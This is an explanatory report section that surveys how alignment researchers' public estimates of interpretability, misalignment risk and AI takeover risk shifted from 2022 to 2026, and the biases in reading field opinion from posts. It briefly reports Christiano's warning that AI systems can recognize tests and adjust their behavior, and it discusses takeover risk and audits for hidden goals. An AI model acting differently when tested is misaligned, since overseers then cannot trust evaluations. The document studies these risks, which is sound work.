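Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, thinks political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Greenblatt also took part in the December 2023 dialogue on interpretability, but that discussion was about how much of a model's performance an explanation must cover. Because this is a different quantity from existential risk, comparing the two statements cannot show whether he changed his mind.

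Yudkowsky and Soares seem not to have changed their estimates of verifiability. In an early post, Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general but its alignment does not keep up. He expected this to break many of the system's alignment properties. Yudkowsky made his main arguments in 2022. In their 2025 book, the two still did not expect readable models to solve the problem, so progress in interpretability gives them little reason to revise their estimates.

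Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026 was more alarming than most, but it too rested mainly on other grounds. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He cited the speed of progress, security too weak to prevent theft, and company governance too immature to respond well. He also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next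 year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

The part of his argument closest to verification is about behavioral tests. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he warned in one of the Toronto lectures that AI systems can recognize tests and adjust their behavior. That is a reason to want better ways of examining models, but he did not present it as a judgment on interpretability.

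### The record so far

| Person | Date | What the estimate concerns | Statement | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah | July 2024 | Understanding | Superposition is no longer the main obstacle, but five hurdles remain | Dictionary learning results |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Understanding | A distant goal now seems within reach | Recent interpretability breakthroughs |
| Nanda | July 2025 | Understanding | Near-complete understanding is no longer realistic | The messiness of models |
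| Nanda | July 2025 | Detection | Probes are very promising, but no method can give a guarantee | Probes' success in his team's tests |
| Hubinger | November 2025 | Risk of misalignment | 1–5% from pretraining alone, down from 5–10% | Scaling up pretraining did not produce agents |
| Leike | January 2026 | Ease of aligning models | More optimistic than ever, after being nervous in early 2025 | Audit scores and simple training fixes |
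| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2022 to 2025 | Catastrophe | No apparent change | Detecting a bad goal does not show how to avoid one |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Catastrophe | High risk of takeover within three years | Speed of progress, weak security and governance |

Only Olah, Amodei and Nanda attribute a change in their views to interpretability research. Olah and Amodei became more optimistic about understanding models, while Nanda became less so. This difference is partly due to their starting expectations, since Nanda had hoped for a nearly complete account of a model and Amodei had felt the goal was far away.

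### Inferring a field's opinion from public posts

These statements are good evidence of what particular people thought and why, but a poor measure of how opinion in the field changed. For example, Leike expressed his nervousness in early 2025 in an internal memo and described it publicly only after he had become more optimistic. Someone who had read only his public statements from 2023 and 2026 would have seen optimism both times and missed the nervous period in between.

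People also publish to influence opinion. Nanda admitted writing the post about his team's disappointing SAE results "slightly provocatively" because he wanted the field to put less effort into SAEs. Some readers wrongly concluded that he thought SAEs were useless. Summaries can exaggerate a researcher's views further. Wiblin introduced the 2025 interview by calling Nanda's old ambition "probably dead", but Nanda said that it "just hasn't worked out very well" and that he did not want people to give up on the field.

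Selective publication can create the appearance of a trend when overall opinion has not changed. Nanda estimated that the field had a couple of hundred people. Suppose that 20 of 200 researchers become more pessimistic and 20 become more optimistic. If 30% of the new pessimists write about it but only 10% of the new optimists do, readers will see six pessimistic posts and two optimistic ones. The bias could also favor optimism. Nanda thought that outsiders mostly hear about a field's exciting successes, and that researchers in a young field favor projects where they expect to make progress.

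The statements are also not independent, because Amodei, Olah, Hubinger and Leike all work at Anthropic, and Nanda once worked there under Olah. Hubinger thanked 19 people for comments on his essay, including Olah, Leike and Buck Shlegeris, a researcher known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. His thanks do not show that they agreed with the essay.

Nanda's account may also be inaccurate because he was describing in 2025 what he had believed four or five years earlier, and people tend to recall their old views in light of what happened later.

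In May 2024, Casper assigned probabilities to ten predictions, and the prediction market based on them had a deadline. But the predictions concerned practical achievements with sparse autoencoders more than confidence in a model's alignment. In July 2025, Nanda predicted that reading a model's chain of thought would remain valuable for perhaps another one to three years. Lindsey reported 17 months later that written reasoning was becoming less informative, which is consistent with Nanda's forecast, though that forecast is about a black-box method.

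Measuring how estimates of verifiability have changed would require asking the same random sample of researchers the same questions at least twice. Asking "Are you optimistic about interpretability?" would mix up all three quantities. It would be better to describe a particular audit, tell respondents to assume a 10% chance of a hidden goal beforehand, and ask what the chance is if the audit finds nothing. An answer of 9% would mean the researcher thinks the audit provides almost no verification, while 1% would mean it provides a great deal.
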